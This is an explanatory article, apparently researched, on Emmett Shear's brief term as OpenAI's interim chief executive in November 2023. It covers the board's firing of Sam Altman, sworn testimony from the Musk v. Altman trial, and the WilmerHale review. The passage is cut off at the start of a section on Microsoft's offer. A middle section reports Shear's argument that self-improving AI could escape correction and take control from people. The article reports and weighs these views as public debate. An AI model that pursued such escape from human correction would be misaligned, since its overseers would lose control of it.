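# Emmett Shear as interim chief executive of OpenAI, November 2023

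## How did Emmett Shear come to be appointed?

Emmett Shear, an American entrepreneur best known for the video-streaming company Twitch, ran OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for about two days in November 2023. On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. On Sunday 19 November, the board replaced Murati with Shear, the company's third chief executive in three days. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return.

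Much of the best evidence about that weekend comes from a lawsuit that has little to do with Shear. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it early funding, sued in 2024. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the company's non-profit mission. A federal court in Oakland, California, tried the case, Musk v. Altman, in April and May 2026. Fast Company Middle East's *The OpenAI lawsuit became a master class* reports that Musk lost before the jury and the judge upheld the result. The court released private texts and Slack messages from November 2023, and the people who had fired Altman testified under oath. This evidence is more reliable than the press coverage of the time, which relied on unnamed sources. Still, the witnesses were recalling events from more than a year earlier, and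 most had a stake in how the firing looks.

### The board and the firing

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money, capped what investors could earn, and left the non-profit in control. Henshall (2023), in *Who Is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's New CEO?*, notes that most of the non-profit's directors held no equity in the company and that under OpenAI's charter the "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity, not to investors. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. A handful of directors could hire and fire the chief executive, and the by-laws let a majority of them remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

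By the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's board had six directors: Altman; Brockman; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Three other directors had left earlier in the year, which turned out to be important. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the record of sworn testimony from 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

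Four of the board's six votes were enough to dismiss Altman. Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed the document dismissing him and appointing Murati on 16 November, and OpenAI announced it the next day. According to *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023), published that afternoon, the stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The announcement gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours.

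Directors later gave examples. Toner said on a podcast that Altman had withheld information for years and in some cases had been "outright lying to the board", and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). McCauley agreed in a deposition that six matters listed by a lawyer had counted against Altman, according to extracts Heath published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. One was Altman's assurance that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

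Before the firing, Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct, and he testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Murati had therefore supplied much of the directors' case, which gave them some reason to expect her support when they put her in charge.

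### Why the board replaced Murati

By Saturday the board was already in talks about reversing its decision to remove Altman. According to a report by The Verge, cited in a Fortune (2023) timeline, the directors had agreed "in principle" to resign and reinstate him, then wavered and let a 5 p.m. Pacific deadline pass, with a mass resignation of staff expected. That night Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in a memo that the company was "optimistic" about getting Altman and Brockman back. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, was in line for a seat on a new board.

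On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate and posted a photograph of himself holding a visitor's badge, captioned "First and last time I ever wear one of these." Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, was central to the talks. The main obstacle seems to have been who would sit on the board afterwards. The court exhibits include 78 texts that Altman and Murati exchanged over 14 hours. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, by The Verge's Hayden Field, is the fullest published account of them. In one text, Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", and that Altman and Nadella had rejected it and wanted to start on a "plan b".

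Murati, meanwhile, was using the post the board had given her to bring Altman back. Bloomberg reported on Sunday that she was working to rehire him and Brockman. The texts support this report and indicate that the board knew. When Altman asked Murati whether D'Angelo knew she had rehired him, she said yes.

Toner testified that Murati had told the directors she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati was best placed to do that, because she could have told her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the firing. Toner said Murati showed no interest in doing so and was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow", without realising "that she was the wind".

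Murati explained herself differently in video testimony, which Robertson, Lopatto and Field summarised in The Verge's live coverage of the trial. She said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She stood by her criticisms of Altman, but presented them as complaints about his management. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Murati could think Altman a poor manager and also think that firing him would wreck the company, and Sutskever, who had wanted Altman dismissed, came to fear the same outcome. It is unclear from either account whether Murati gave up the post or lost it, but on both accounts a board that meant to keep Altman out could hardly leave her in charge.

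By Sunday evening the board meant to keep Altman out. Murati told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. She wrote that they "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi". OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Murati was paraphrasing the directors to an ally in the middle of a fight, but Sutskever's testimony makes her account easier to believe. He recalled a meeting at which OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As he remembered it, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.

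### Who else the board considered

The board had other candidates in mind before Shear. Press reports at the time said it had approached Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the software-hosting service GitHub, and Alex Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. Both reportedly declined. No sworn testimony confirms either approach, and the order in which the board contacted people is unclear.

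The approach to Anthropic is better documented. Anthropic is a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Toner told the other directors on a call, on the Saturday or the Sunday, about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Both Amodeis joined a second call. Sutskever remembered the Anthropic side expressing excitement and also raising practical obstacles, though he could not say what they were. He was "very unhappy" about the idea. The other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks lasted "extremely briefly" and did not lead to a merger.

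Toner has publicly disputed part of this. Marketing AI Institute, which reported her objection, wrote that Sutskever had named her as the person who suggested the merger, but he testified that he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted Toner. According to reports from 2023, the board approached Anthropic and Dario Amodei declined. Who made the first contact therefore remains disputed, but in both the testimony and the reports, the idea came up that weekend and was soon dropped. The episode also indicates that most of the directors would at least consider handing OpenAI to a competitor before they would hand it back to Altman.

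### The call to Shear

Shear had no position at OpenAI before his appointment, but he had long been part of the same start-up circles as Altman. After Yale, he joined the first class of the start-up incubator Y Combinator in 2005. Altman was in the same class with another company and later became the incubator's president. Shear and a childhood friend, Justin Kan, built an online calendar there and sold it for about $250,000. With two partners, they then launched Justin.tv, which began as a round-the-clock broadcast of Kan's life from a camera strapped to his head. Kan stopped after eight months, and the founders opened the site to anyone who wanted to stream live video. Video games drew such a large audience that the founders spun off a separate service for them, Twitch, in 2011. Amazon bought Twitch for $970 million in 2014, and Shear stayed on as chief executive until March 2023, when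 he resigned after the birth of his son.

Shear described his appointment in a long post on X, which Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* reprinted in full. He wrote that he was "happily avoiding full time employment" when the board called, and that he consulted his family, thought about it for "just a few hours" and accepted because he felt "that I had a duty to help if I could". He did not say who had called or who had put his name forward, and this is still unclear. He had publicly favoured a slowdown in advanced AI development, but he wrote that he had asked about the reasons for the firing before he accepted, and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

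Shear took only a few hours to decide to run a company then valued at tens of billions of dollars. The rest of the weekend was similarly hurried. Asked about the process that led up to the firing, Sutskever called it "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

### The order of events on Sunday evening

The published times for Sunday evening conflict, and some of them must be wrong. Bloomberg reported Murati's plan to rehire Altman only minutes before The Information reported that Shear had the job, according to Robison (2023), in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*. Robison's article is stamped 11:55 p.m. Eastern, or 8:55 p.m. in San Francisco, but that time may belong to an earlier version, since the caption still describes Murati as interim chief executive. The Internet Archive saved a copy of The Information's story at 9:46 p.m. Pacific, so the news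 was out by then, and probably by about nine.

Murati's texts to Altman must be earlier. Field has Altman asking at "around 2:30am" on Monday whether things looked "directionally good or bad". Murati answered: "Directionally very bad." Altman offered to walk away if that would help, and asked why the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. They wanted a new chief executive in place that night, Murati replied, and not her. Altman asked who. "New guy is rando twitch guy," she wrote, "rando" being slang for a random nobody. (The line became a joke on X after the trial made it public, and people set the texts to music, as Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reported.)

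Field says Altman asked for the name at 2:30 a.m. but gives no time zone. If it were Pacific time, he would have been asking an hour and a half after Shear had announced it himself at 1 a.m., the time given at the end of Shear's post. Eastern time is also unlikely, because 2:30 a.m. in New York is 11:30 p.m. in San Francisco, long after the press had the story. Universal time (UTC), which is eight hours ahead of San Francisco in November, fits better because it puts Altman's question at about 6:30 p.m. on Sunday. The board would then have settled on Shear by early evening or soon after, and so had probably telephoned him by the afternoon.

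Toner's announcement is harder to date. The exhibits include a Slack message in which she told the whole company that Shear was the new interim chief executive. A published transcription dates it to 1:42 a.m. UTC on Monday, or 5:42 p.m. on Sunday in San Francisco. If that is right, every employee could have read Shear's name most of an hour before Altman asked Murati for news, and about three hours before any reporter had it, which is hard to believe of a company that was leaking all weekend. The transcription also contradicts its UTC label by describing the message as coming late on Sunday night, Pacific time. The 1:42 a.m. may instead be Eastern time, which would make it 10:42 p.m. in San Francisco, or Pacific time, which would put the message after Shear's post, but the evidence does not show which.

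### The reaction that night

Sutskever told staff on Sunday night that Shear would take over and Altman would not return, The Information reported. The news completely reversed the outlook in Kwon's optimistic memo, which employees had read a day earlier. Emily Chang of Bloomberg posted that Altman was "in shock". Dozens of employees announced that they were resigning, The Information reported. Murati texted Altman that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this", and shortly afterwards Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.

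In his 1 a.m. post, which also set out a plan for his first 30 days, Shear wrote that the company had handled Altman's removal "very badly" and that this had "seriously damaged our trust". On Monday hundreds of employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. They did not object to Shear himself, but one of their complaints was that the board had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company". Murati's signature came first, although, if Toner's testimony is accurate, Murati had told the directors that she did not want the job on the terms they could offer.

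## What had Shear said about AI risk, and did it affect the appointment?

Most of what the press wrote about Shear's views on AI that week came from old posts on X and the AI chapter of a podcast episode released five months earlier, on 16 June 2023. In the episode, The Logan Bartlett Show's *Emmett Shear (Co-Founder, Twitch)* (2023), Logan Bartlett, an investor at the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures, interviewed Shear for nearly two and a half hours, mostly about Twitch and management. The chapter on AI lasts just under 19 minutes.

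### The argument in the interview

*Altman@Microsoft, Shear@OpenAI, Chaos@Everywhere*, a video commentary made on the Monday of the crisis, plays almost two minutes of Shear arguing that AI is dangerous. He said existing AI is already an intelligence, though not a very smart one, because it can solve problems and "make arbitrary plans". As it improves, he argued, it will be able to solve problems in programming, chip design, materials science and power production, which together are everything needed to build an AI. People will then be able to use the system to improve itself. Shear said this was already happening "with humans in the loop", and he expected the loop to tighten until the system could improve itself without them, "at which point it will get very fast very quickly". He called that kind of intelligence "intrinsically very dangerous" because "intelligence is power". Humans dominate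 the planet, he said, almost entirely because they are smarter than the other animals.

The comparison with animals gives a reason to think that a much smarter system could take control from people, but not that it would. Shear came closer to explaining why it would a year later, in Clearer Thinking's *Worldviews, altruism, and embracing variance* (2024), an interview with Spencer Greenberg. He likened self-improvement to a critical nuclear reaction, a process with no clear end point, and said that it could be dangerous on the scale of the end of the world if it were "aimed in the wrong direction". The danger therefore depends on the system having the wrong goals as well as on how fast it improves. If a system improved slowly, its developers might notice that its goals were wrong and correct them, but a system that improved very fast might be beyond correction by the time anyone noticed.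 A sceptic could reply that chip factories and power stations take years to build, which could keep self-improvement slow however good the designs became, or that developers might turn out to be competent at setting a system's goals.

Shear thought the stakes went beyond human extinction. He spoke of the "potential destruction of all value in the light cone". The light cone is the part of the universe that anything leaving Earth could reach. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI CEO* quoted him comparing the result to "a universe-destroying bomb" that would also destroy any other species in its path.

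He also presented himself as an unlikely person to be saying this. He was normally "the techno-optimist", he told Bartlett, and according to IT World Canada he said he was generally opposed to regulating technology. He added that he owned no equity in any AI company. Some people suspect that AI companies talk up the danger of their products in order to raise money or to obtain rules that suit them, and Shear was pointing out that he had nothing to gain either way. (Five months later he was running one of the companies.)

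### Yudkowsky and the range of 5 to 50 percent

Much of this argument is familiar from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has warned for two decades that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. "I buy his doom argument," Shear told Bartlett, as quoted in AIPressRoom's *OpenAI’s New CEO Said Something Terrifying a Few Months Ago*. He said he accepted the argument's logic, but he did not share Yudkowsky's confidence that "we're all doomed for sure". Shear put his own p(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction, at between 5 and 50 percent.

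A person can accept an argument's logic and still give its conclusion as little as a 5 percent chance if they doubt its premises. Suppose the argument needs four independent things to be true. Someone who gives each of them an 80 percent chance should give all four together about 41 percent, and someone who gives each a 50 percent chance should give all four about 6 percent. Moderate doubt about each step is therefore enough to produce roughly Shear's range. A person would have to be nearly certain of every step for this argument to make them nearly certain of doom.

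Shear called the range a "bid-ask spread", the gap between the price at which a trader will buy something and the higher price at which they will sell it. Taken literally, this means he would pay up to 5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar in the event of doom, would sell one for at least 50 cents, and would not trade at prices in between. He said the spread was wide because he had "a lot of uncertainty".

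By giving this range, Shear denied both that the risk is negligible and that doom is more likely than not. He was not offering the midpoint, 27.5 percent, as a best guess, and people who quoted only the 50 presented the upper end of his range as his opinion. The prediction site Manifold has a small market, *P(Doom)*, on the next figure Shear gives. It does not count a range wider than 15 points as an answer, and its description records that in June 2023 he "did not give a specific p(doom)".

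A range this wide can still guide decisions somewhat. If the loss would be total, even a 1-in-20 chance of it justifies a good deal of expense and delay. The range is much less help in deciding how much of either to accept, since a precaution that is clearly justified at 50 percent may not be at 5 percent.

Shear's most quoted remark, that the risk "should cause you to shit your pants", also reads a little differently in context. Bartlett had just said that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, put the risk at about 25 to 50 percent, and that most AI researchers seem to give "some percentage". Shear was responding to how many people in the field took the possibility seriously, not only to the size of his own estimate.

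### A slowdown rather than a pause

The narrator of *Altman@Microsoft, Shear@OpenAI, Chaos@Everywhere* reads out a September 2023 post in which Shear first favoured a pause in AI development, then corrected himself: "or rather I'm in favor of a slowdown". He argued that "we can't learn how to build a safe AI without experimenting", and that experiments need progress. He concluded that "we probably shouldn't be barreling ahead at max speed either".

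Shear claimed in the post that safety research needs advanced systems to work on. An AI company could use that claim to justify its own existence, and it is also an argument against stopping development altogether. In the last sentence, he criticized how the leading companies, including OpenAI, were behaving. He did not say in the post who should slow down or how anyone would enforce it.

### The old posts and the critics

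After Shear got the job, people searched his old posts for worse statements. In the post that did the most damage, he wrote that he would rather "the actual literal Nazis" took over the world forever than "flip a coin on the end of all value". Gizmodo noted that he was referring to an AI catastrophe. The post is a thought experiment about which of two terrible outcomes is worse. Shear's reasoning is that even a permanent tyranny leaves something of value in existence, while the coin flip carries an even chance of leaving nothing. One can find the comparison grotesque, or think that it badly underrates what permanent Nazi rule would mean, without taking it for sympathy with Nazis. A coin flip is a 50 percent risk, the top of Shear's range, so we can't infer from the post what he would have accepted to avoid a 5 percent risk.

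Another post compared an internship at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, to selling his soul. But Satya Nadella showed no sign of minding. In the post announcing that Altman was joining Microsoft, he wrote that he looked forward to "getting to know Emmett Shear" (Fortune, 2023). *What to know about new OpenAI interim CEO Emmett Shear* (Zahn, 2023) reports a third post, from the Wednesday before the firing, in which Shear wrote that most of a chief executive's job was "very automatable", while allowing for "the occasional key decisions you can't replace". Gizmodo left out the second half and reported him as saying that companies do not need chief executives. AIPressRoom also mentions, without quoting them, posts about rape fantasies, which have no apparent connection with AI.

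Critics also pointed to Shear's links to Yudkowsky, who had given him a cameo in a work of Harry Potter fan fiction about rational thinking. The cameo was a birthday present, according to 404 Media, which Gizmodo cites. The fan fiction is popular among effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them regard AI as a leading threat. Shear shares that worry but is a poor fit for the movement. Asked about effective altruism on Clearer Thinking, he said that it "sounds like a good idea and someone should try it". He objected to the belief that one can rank the world's problems and find the most important, and asked "How do you know?" of people who, for example, conclude that AI risk is the only thing worth working on.

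Critics objected to Shear for different reasons. Gizmodo complained that he was a "doomer" whom the board had failed to vet. Joost van Dreunen, who teaches business at New York University, worried about Shear's record as a manager. In remarks carried by AIPressRoom's *Meet Emmett Shear, OpenAI’s ‘Highly Intelligent, Socially Awkward’ Interim CEO*, he argued that Twitch had succeeded "almost in spite of its management" and had put making money ahead of investing in its users. This was nearly the opposite of the fear that Shear would sacrifice OpenAI's business to his principles, and arguably more relevant to running a company of some 770 people.

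### Did the board choose Shear for these views?

Several writers thought Shear's views on AI risk had influenced his appointment. Gizmodo stated that the board had "undoubtedly" picked him for his "AI doomer perspective", but cited nobody. IT World Canada was more careful, suggesting that the Bartlett interview might be "one key" to the choice. Both inferred the directors' motives from Shear's opinions. Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023) did report on the directors' own views, saying that several of them had deep concerns about the dangers of advanced AI. But this was Axios' own description, offered to help explain why they had fired Altman, and Shear himself said that the firing was not over any specific disagreement on safety.

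The inference is plausible. Murati's text about the directors not wanting Altman's "hand on agi" suggests that they cared a great deal about who would be in charge of the technology, so they probably also cared whether a candidate thought it might end the world. But the directors' testimony described above explains only why they wanted Altman out and found Murati unsuitable, not why they chose Shear. The other candidates they reportedly approached offer little support for the theory either. Dario Amodei fits it well, since Anthropic had a reputation for caution, but Nat Friedman and Alex Wang were better known for building businesses. Shear was also an obvious choice on practical grounds, because he had run a large technology company for years, was out of work, and could start that night.

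In a postscript to his announcement, Shear wrote that he was not "crazy enough" to take the job "without board support for commercializing our awesome models". If that is accurate, the directors had agreed before he started that OpenAI would go on selling its products, so they can hardly have hired him to end sales. Henshall took the remark as a sign of a "business-led approach". Shear did have strong reason to sound reassuring, since he was writing at one in the morning to employees, customers and investors who were all thinking of leaving. But it would have been foolish to invent the board's support when four directors could have contradicted him.

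Shear barely mentioned AI risk when explaining why he accepted the job. He told Clearer Thinking that he thought he could help whether or not the board had made a terrible mistake, partly because he did not really want to be chief executive. His views on AI risk probably made him more acceptable to the directors, and may have been why they thought of him. But there is little evidence that they hired him to slow OpenAI down, and that claim fits poorly with what he said they had agreed to.

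### Selling AI while wanting it to slow down

The postscript is compatible with the September post, though some of the coverage treated it as a retreat. Selling access to existing models is different from building more powerful ones, and Shear feared systems that can improve themselves, which nobody was selling in 2023. Someone can also want the whole industry to slow down without being committed to slowing down alone. If OpenAI had slowed down on its own that week, its staff had a standing offer to continue their work at Microsoft.

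The incentives still create a tension. Revenue from today's models pays for the next ones, and customers and investors expect those to be better. A chief executive who believes in a slowdown but says "everyone or no one" will never see that condition met, and so will act just like one who does not believe in it. A sacrifice, such as lobbying for binding limits or holding back a model, would distinguish the two. Shear's plan for his first 30 days included no such step. It covered an investigation, listening to people, and rebuilding the management team, which is perhaps all one could expect when the company was in danger of losing its entire staff.

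Shear later distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of AI. In June 2024 he told Clearer Thinking that society should treat AI tools like any other technology and wait for actual harms before regulating them. For work on AI that could build better AI, he wanted developers to register and outsiders to track and test their progress. He also wanted everyone to "slow down or stop" near the threshold unless they had very good reason to think they understood what lay beyond it, though he thought it was still "quite far" off. In March 2025 he co-founded Softmax, a company that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people would want. His emphasis has since moved from how fast AI develops to what kind of thing developers are trying to make. In a conversation with Erik Torenberg and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, which The Cognitive Revolution also carried as *Controlling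 Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, he argued that the usual approach to alignment, controlling and steering a system, is fatally flawed. The venture capital firm a16z, which produced the conversation, summarises his alternative as "organic alignment", which means teaching AI systems to care about people so that they can refuse harmful requests. Softmax is pursuing this through simulations in which many AI agents interact. Shear now thinks it could be catastrophic to treat an AGI as a tool if it is really a kind of being, a worry he did not raise with Bartlett in the clip that made him notorious.

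## What investigation did Shear promise, and what became of it?

Shear promised an investigation in the 1 a.m. post confirming his appointment. He had spent Sunday talking to the board, employees and "a small number of major partners". He criticised the board that had just hired him for "the process and communications" around Altman's removal, but did not say whether it had been right to remove him.

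### The 30-day plan

Shear gave himself 30 days to do three things. He would bring in an independent investigator to examine "the entire process leading up to this point" and write "a full report". He would keep talking to employees, partners, investors and customers, and "share the key takeaways". He would also rebuild the management team, which had lost several senior people since Friday, so that it could "drive results for our customers". Depending on what he learned, he would make changes, "up to and including pushing strongly for significant governance changes if necessary". He warned that some problems would probably take more than a month to fix.

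Shear could only push for changes in governance, because the board could dismiss him. If the report had found fault with the directors, he would have had to persuade them to give up some of their power.

In one sentence, Shear promised that someone from outside the company would conduct a broad inquiry and produce a report. Taken literally, his phrase "the entire process leading up to this point" covers the directors' decision, the way they announced it, the failed talks over the weekend and Shear's own appointment. On any natural reading, that includes the board's conduct, although Shear did not say so outright. It is less clear whether it includes Altman's conduct. An investigator could describe how four directors came to fire their chief executive without deciding whether he had misled them, but that would leave out what most people wanted to know. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Interim CEO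 to Probe ‘Badly Handled’ Altman Exit* (2023), published less than two hours after the post, described a narrower investigation into the process and the communication strategy.

Shear did not say who would choose the investigator. He wrote the plan in the first person, so presumably he meant to do it himself. An investigator he hired would have been independent of Altman, but less obviously independent of the directors, who had appointed Shear and whose decision the investigator would be examining.

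Shear also did not say who would get to read the report. He promised to share what he learned from his conversations, but did not promise to share the investigator's findings. In a postscript he asked readers not to expect all future internal communications to "come through a public channel". Employees might reasonably have hoped to see the report, but he had not promised to publish it.

### No known investigator before Shear left

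Chloe Taylor (2023), in *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement*, puts his tenure at three days, which slightly overstates it. OpenAI announced the deal for Altman's return less than 48 hours after Shear posted his plan.

There is no evidence that Shear hired an investigator in that time. The first known to have been hired was the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board retained on 8 December, according to OpenAI. Shear may have contacted firms privately, but if he had hired one, OpenAI would have had to keep or dismiss it, and nobody has mentioned either.

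The new board announced its own inquiry. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, a pair of messages to staff from late November, Altman and new board chair Bret Taylor both promised a review of "recent events". Altman thanked Shear warmly, but neither man mentioned Shear's inquiry or his 30-day plan.

### The WilmerHale review

Altman wrote in his message that all three members of the initial board, Bret Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, would oversee the review. By 8 December, only Taylor and Summers were on the committee. This was a sensible change, because D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman and the lawyers would be reviewing that decision. Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and chose two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin.

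Neither Taylor nor Summers had been a director when the board fired Altman, so they were more independent of the old board than Shear was. But they were less independent of Altman's return, because they had joined the board under the deal that brought him back. He was running the company again before the lawyers started work. A finding that he was unfit to lead OpenAI would have forced the two directors to reopen the crisis the deal had ended.

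The review covered the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. WilmerHale also examined the management and governance complaints that the old board had received, and others that the firm found itself. This made the review broader than what Shear had promised, since many of those complaints were about Altman. It may also have been narrower in one respect, since OpenAI's summary does not discuss how the old board handled the weekend after the firing. The summary does not mention Shear.

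WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The work took three months, from 8 December 2023 to 8 March 2024, so Shear's 30-day deadline for a full report was probably never realistic.

WilmerHale's lawyers largely agreed with Shear about the process. They found that the directors had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without notifying important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. The directors had expected the firing to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The lawyers attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman. They also concluded that the board's public statement of 17 November, which accused Altman of a lack of candour, had "accurately recounted" the directors' decision and reasons. This means the directors had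 given their real reasons, but it leaves open whether they were right about Altman.

The best-known finding is that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Conduct mandates removal only if it leaves a board no acceptable alternative, and lesser conduct can still give a board good reason to act. The finding is therefore compatible with the view that the directors made a defensible choice and carried it out badly, and also with the view that they overreacted. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, went too far in taking it to mean that the board should not have fired him. Gerut's observation that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust is better supported.

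Along with the findings, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and additional board committees. Three new directors joined the board, and Altman returned to it. Shear had never specified which changes he might push for, so we can't tell whether these would have satisfied him.

### The missing report

Shear promised a "full report", but OpenAI published only a summary of a few paragraphs, which is the clearest difference between the promise and the review. OpenAI's announcement refers to findings and to several occasions on which WilmerHale "briefed" the committee, but it never mentions a report. At the time, people assumed that a longer document existed. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) reported that the lawyers had "submitted their report" and that OpenAI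 had chosen not to publish it.

The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman, summarised in Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, found that no written report of the inquiry had been released. Six people involved in the inquiry said it seemed designed to limit transparency, and it closed without clear findings on the allegations about Altman's integrity. Ronan Farrow, who worked on The New Yorker's investigation, said in the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that some people inside OpenAI felt things had been "covered up or deliberately not documented".

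No report was published, but the claim about motive comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have disliked the outcome. Companies also have ordinary reasons not to put such findings in writing, since a written report can become evidence in a lawsuit, and OpenAI soon faced one from Musk. But a company that wanted to avoid embarrassment would act in much the same way. Altman has said that new directors received oral briefings on the details, which a person involved in the inquiry disputed. Employees who had expected a full account did not get one.

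### Did Shear's promise lead to the review?

No available evidence shows that Shear's plan led to the review. Taylor and Summers described the review as their own initiative, writing in The Economist in 2024 that commissioning it was their first step after the old board asked them to serve. The deal for Altman's return also required an inquiry, which would explain the review even if Shear had never posted his plan.

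The WilmerHale review examined some of the events Shear had promised to investigate, but it was a different inquiry, commissioned by other people. The resemblance is weak evidence of a connection, because an independent inquiry was an obvious thing to propose after a firing that nobody outside the board could explain, and the directors, staff and investors all had reasons to want one. Shear may have made the idea harder to drop by announcing it publicly, but nobody involved has said so.

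### Was safety a reason for the firing?

Shear also wrote in his post that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that". He may not have known much of the detail. He had only a few hours to question the directors before he took the job, and he later reportedly threatened to resign because they would not document their reasons.

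WilmerHale's findings support him less than they first appear to. The firm concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. That list does not include Altman's statements to the board, which were what the directors had complained about. A board can be satisfied that a product is safe and still object that the chief executive misled it about how the company checked its safety.

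Toner made a complaint of this kind in 2024. According to Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, she denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors and said that all four of them had reached the point where they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Some of her examples had nothing to do with safety, but one was that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote an October 2023 paper that favored Anthropic's approach to safety over OpenAI's.

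The 2026 testimony is more specific. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, and she too described a false statement about the legal department. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, an article on the trial, names the deployment of GPT-4 in India as another of the red flags that led to Altman's firing.

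Much of the testimony was about Altman's honesty in general. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes Murati's concern that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley listed the board's "buckets of concerns" as resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. McCauley also connected these concerns to safety, though none of them is itself a disagreement about safety. She said doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

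Sutskever was more direct in treating Altman's dishonesty as a safety problem. According to Techzine, he wrote in the memos he compiled for the directors that Altman's conduct did not create "an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

Shear's first claim therefore holds up if "specific disagreement on safety" means a dispute over policy, such as whether to release a model or how fast to develop the next one. No director has named such a dispute as the reason for the firing. His second claim, that the reasoning was "completely different", does not hold up. Some of the statements that led the board to distrust Altman were about whether OpenAI had followed its own safety procedures, and at least two of the four directors thought his honesty mattered partly because of what the company was building. The post misled readers who concluded from it that safety had nothing to do with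 the firing, though Shear probably did not intend it to.

Altman disputes the accusations. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him testifying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board". The verdict did not resolve this. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had known about and supported the plans for a for-profit company and had sued too late. The jury could side with them without deciding whether Altman had lied to his directors. But Shear's claim was about the directors' reasons, and the evidence about those reasons is still valid even if the directors were wrong about Altman.

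## What part did Shear play in Altman's return?

When Shear began work on Monday 20 November, most of OpenAI's staff were preparing to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. He had just promised a month of investigation and rebuilding. By Tuesday he was helping to negotiate Altman's return, which would end his job.

### Microsoft's offer

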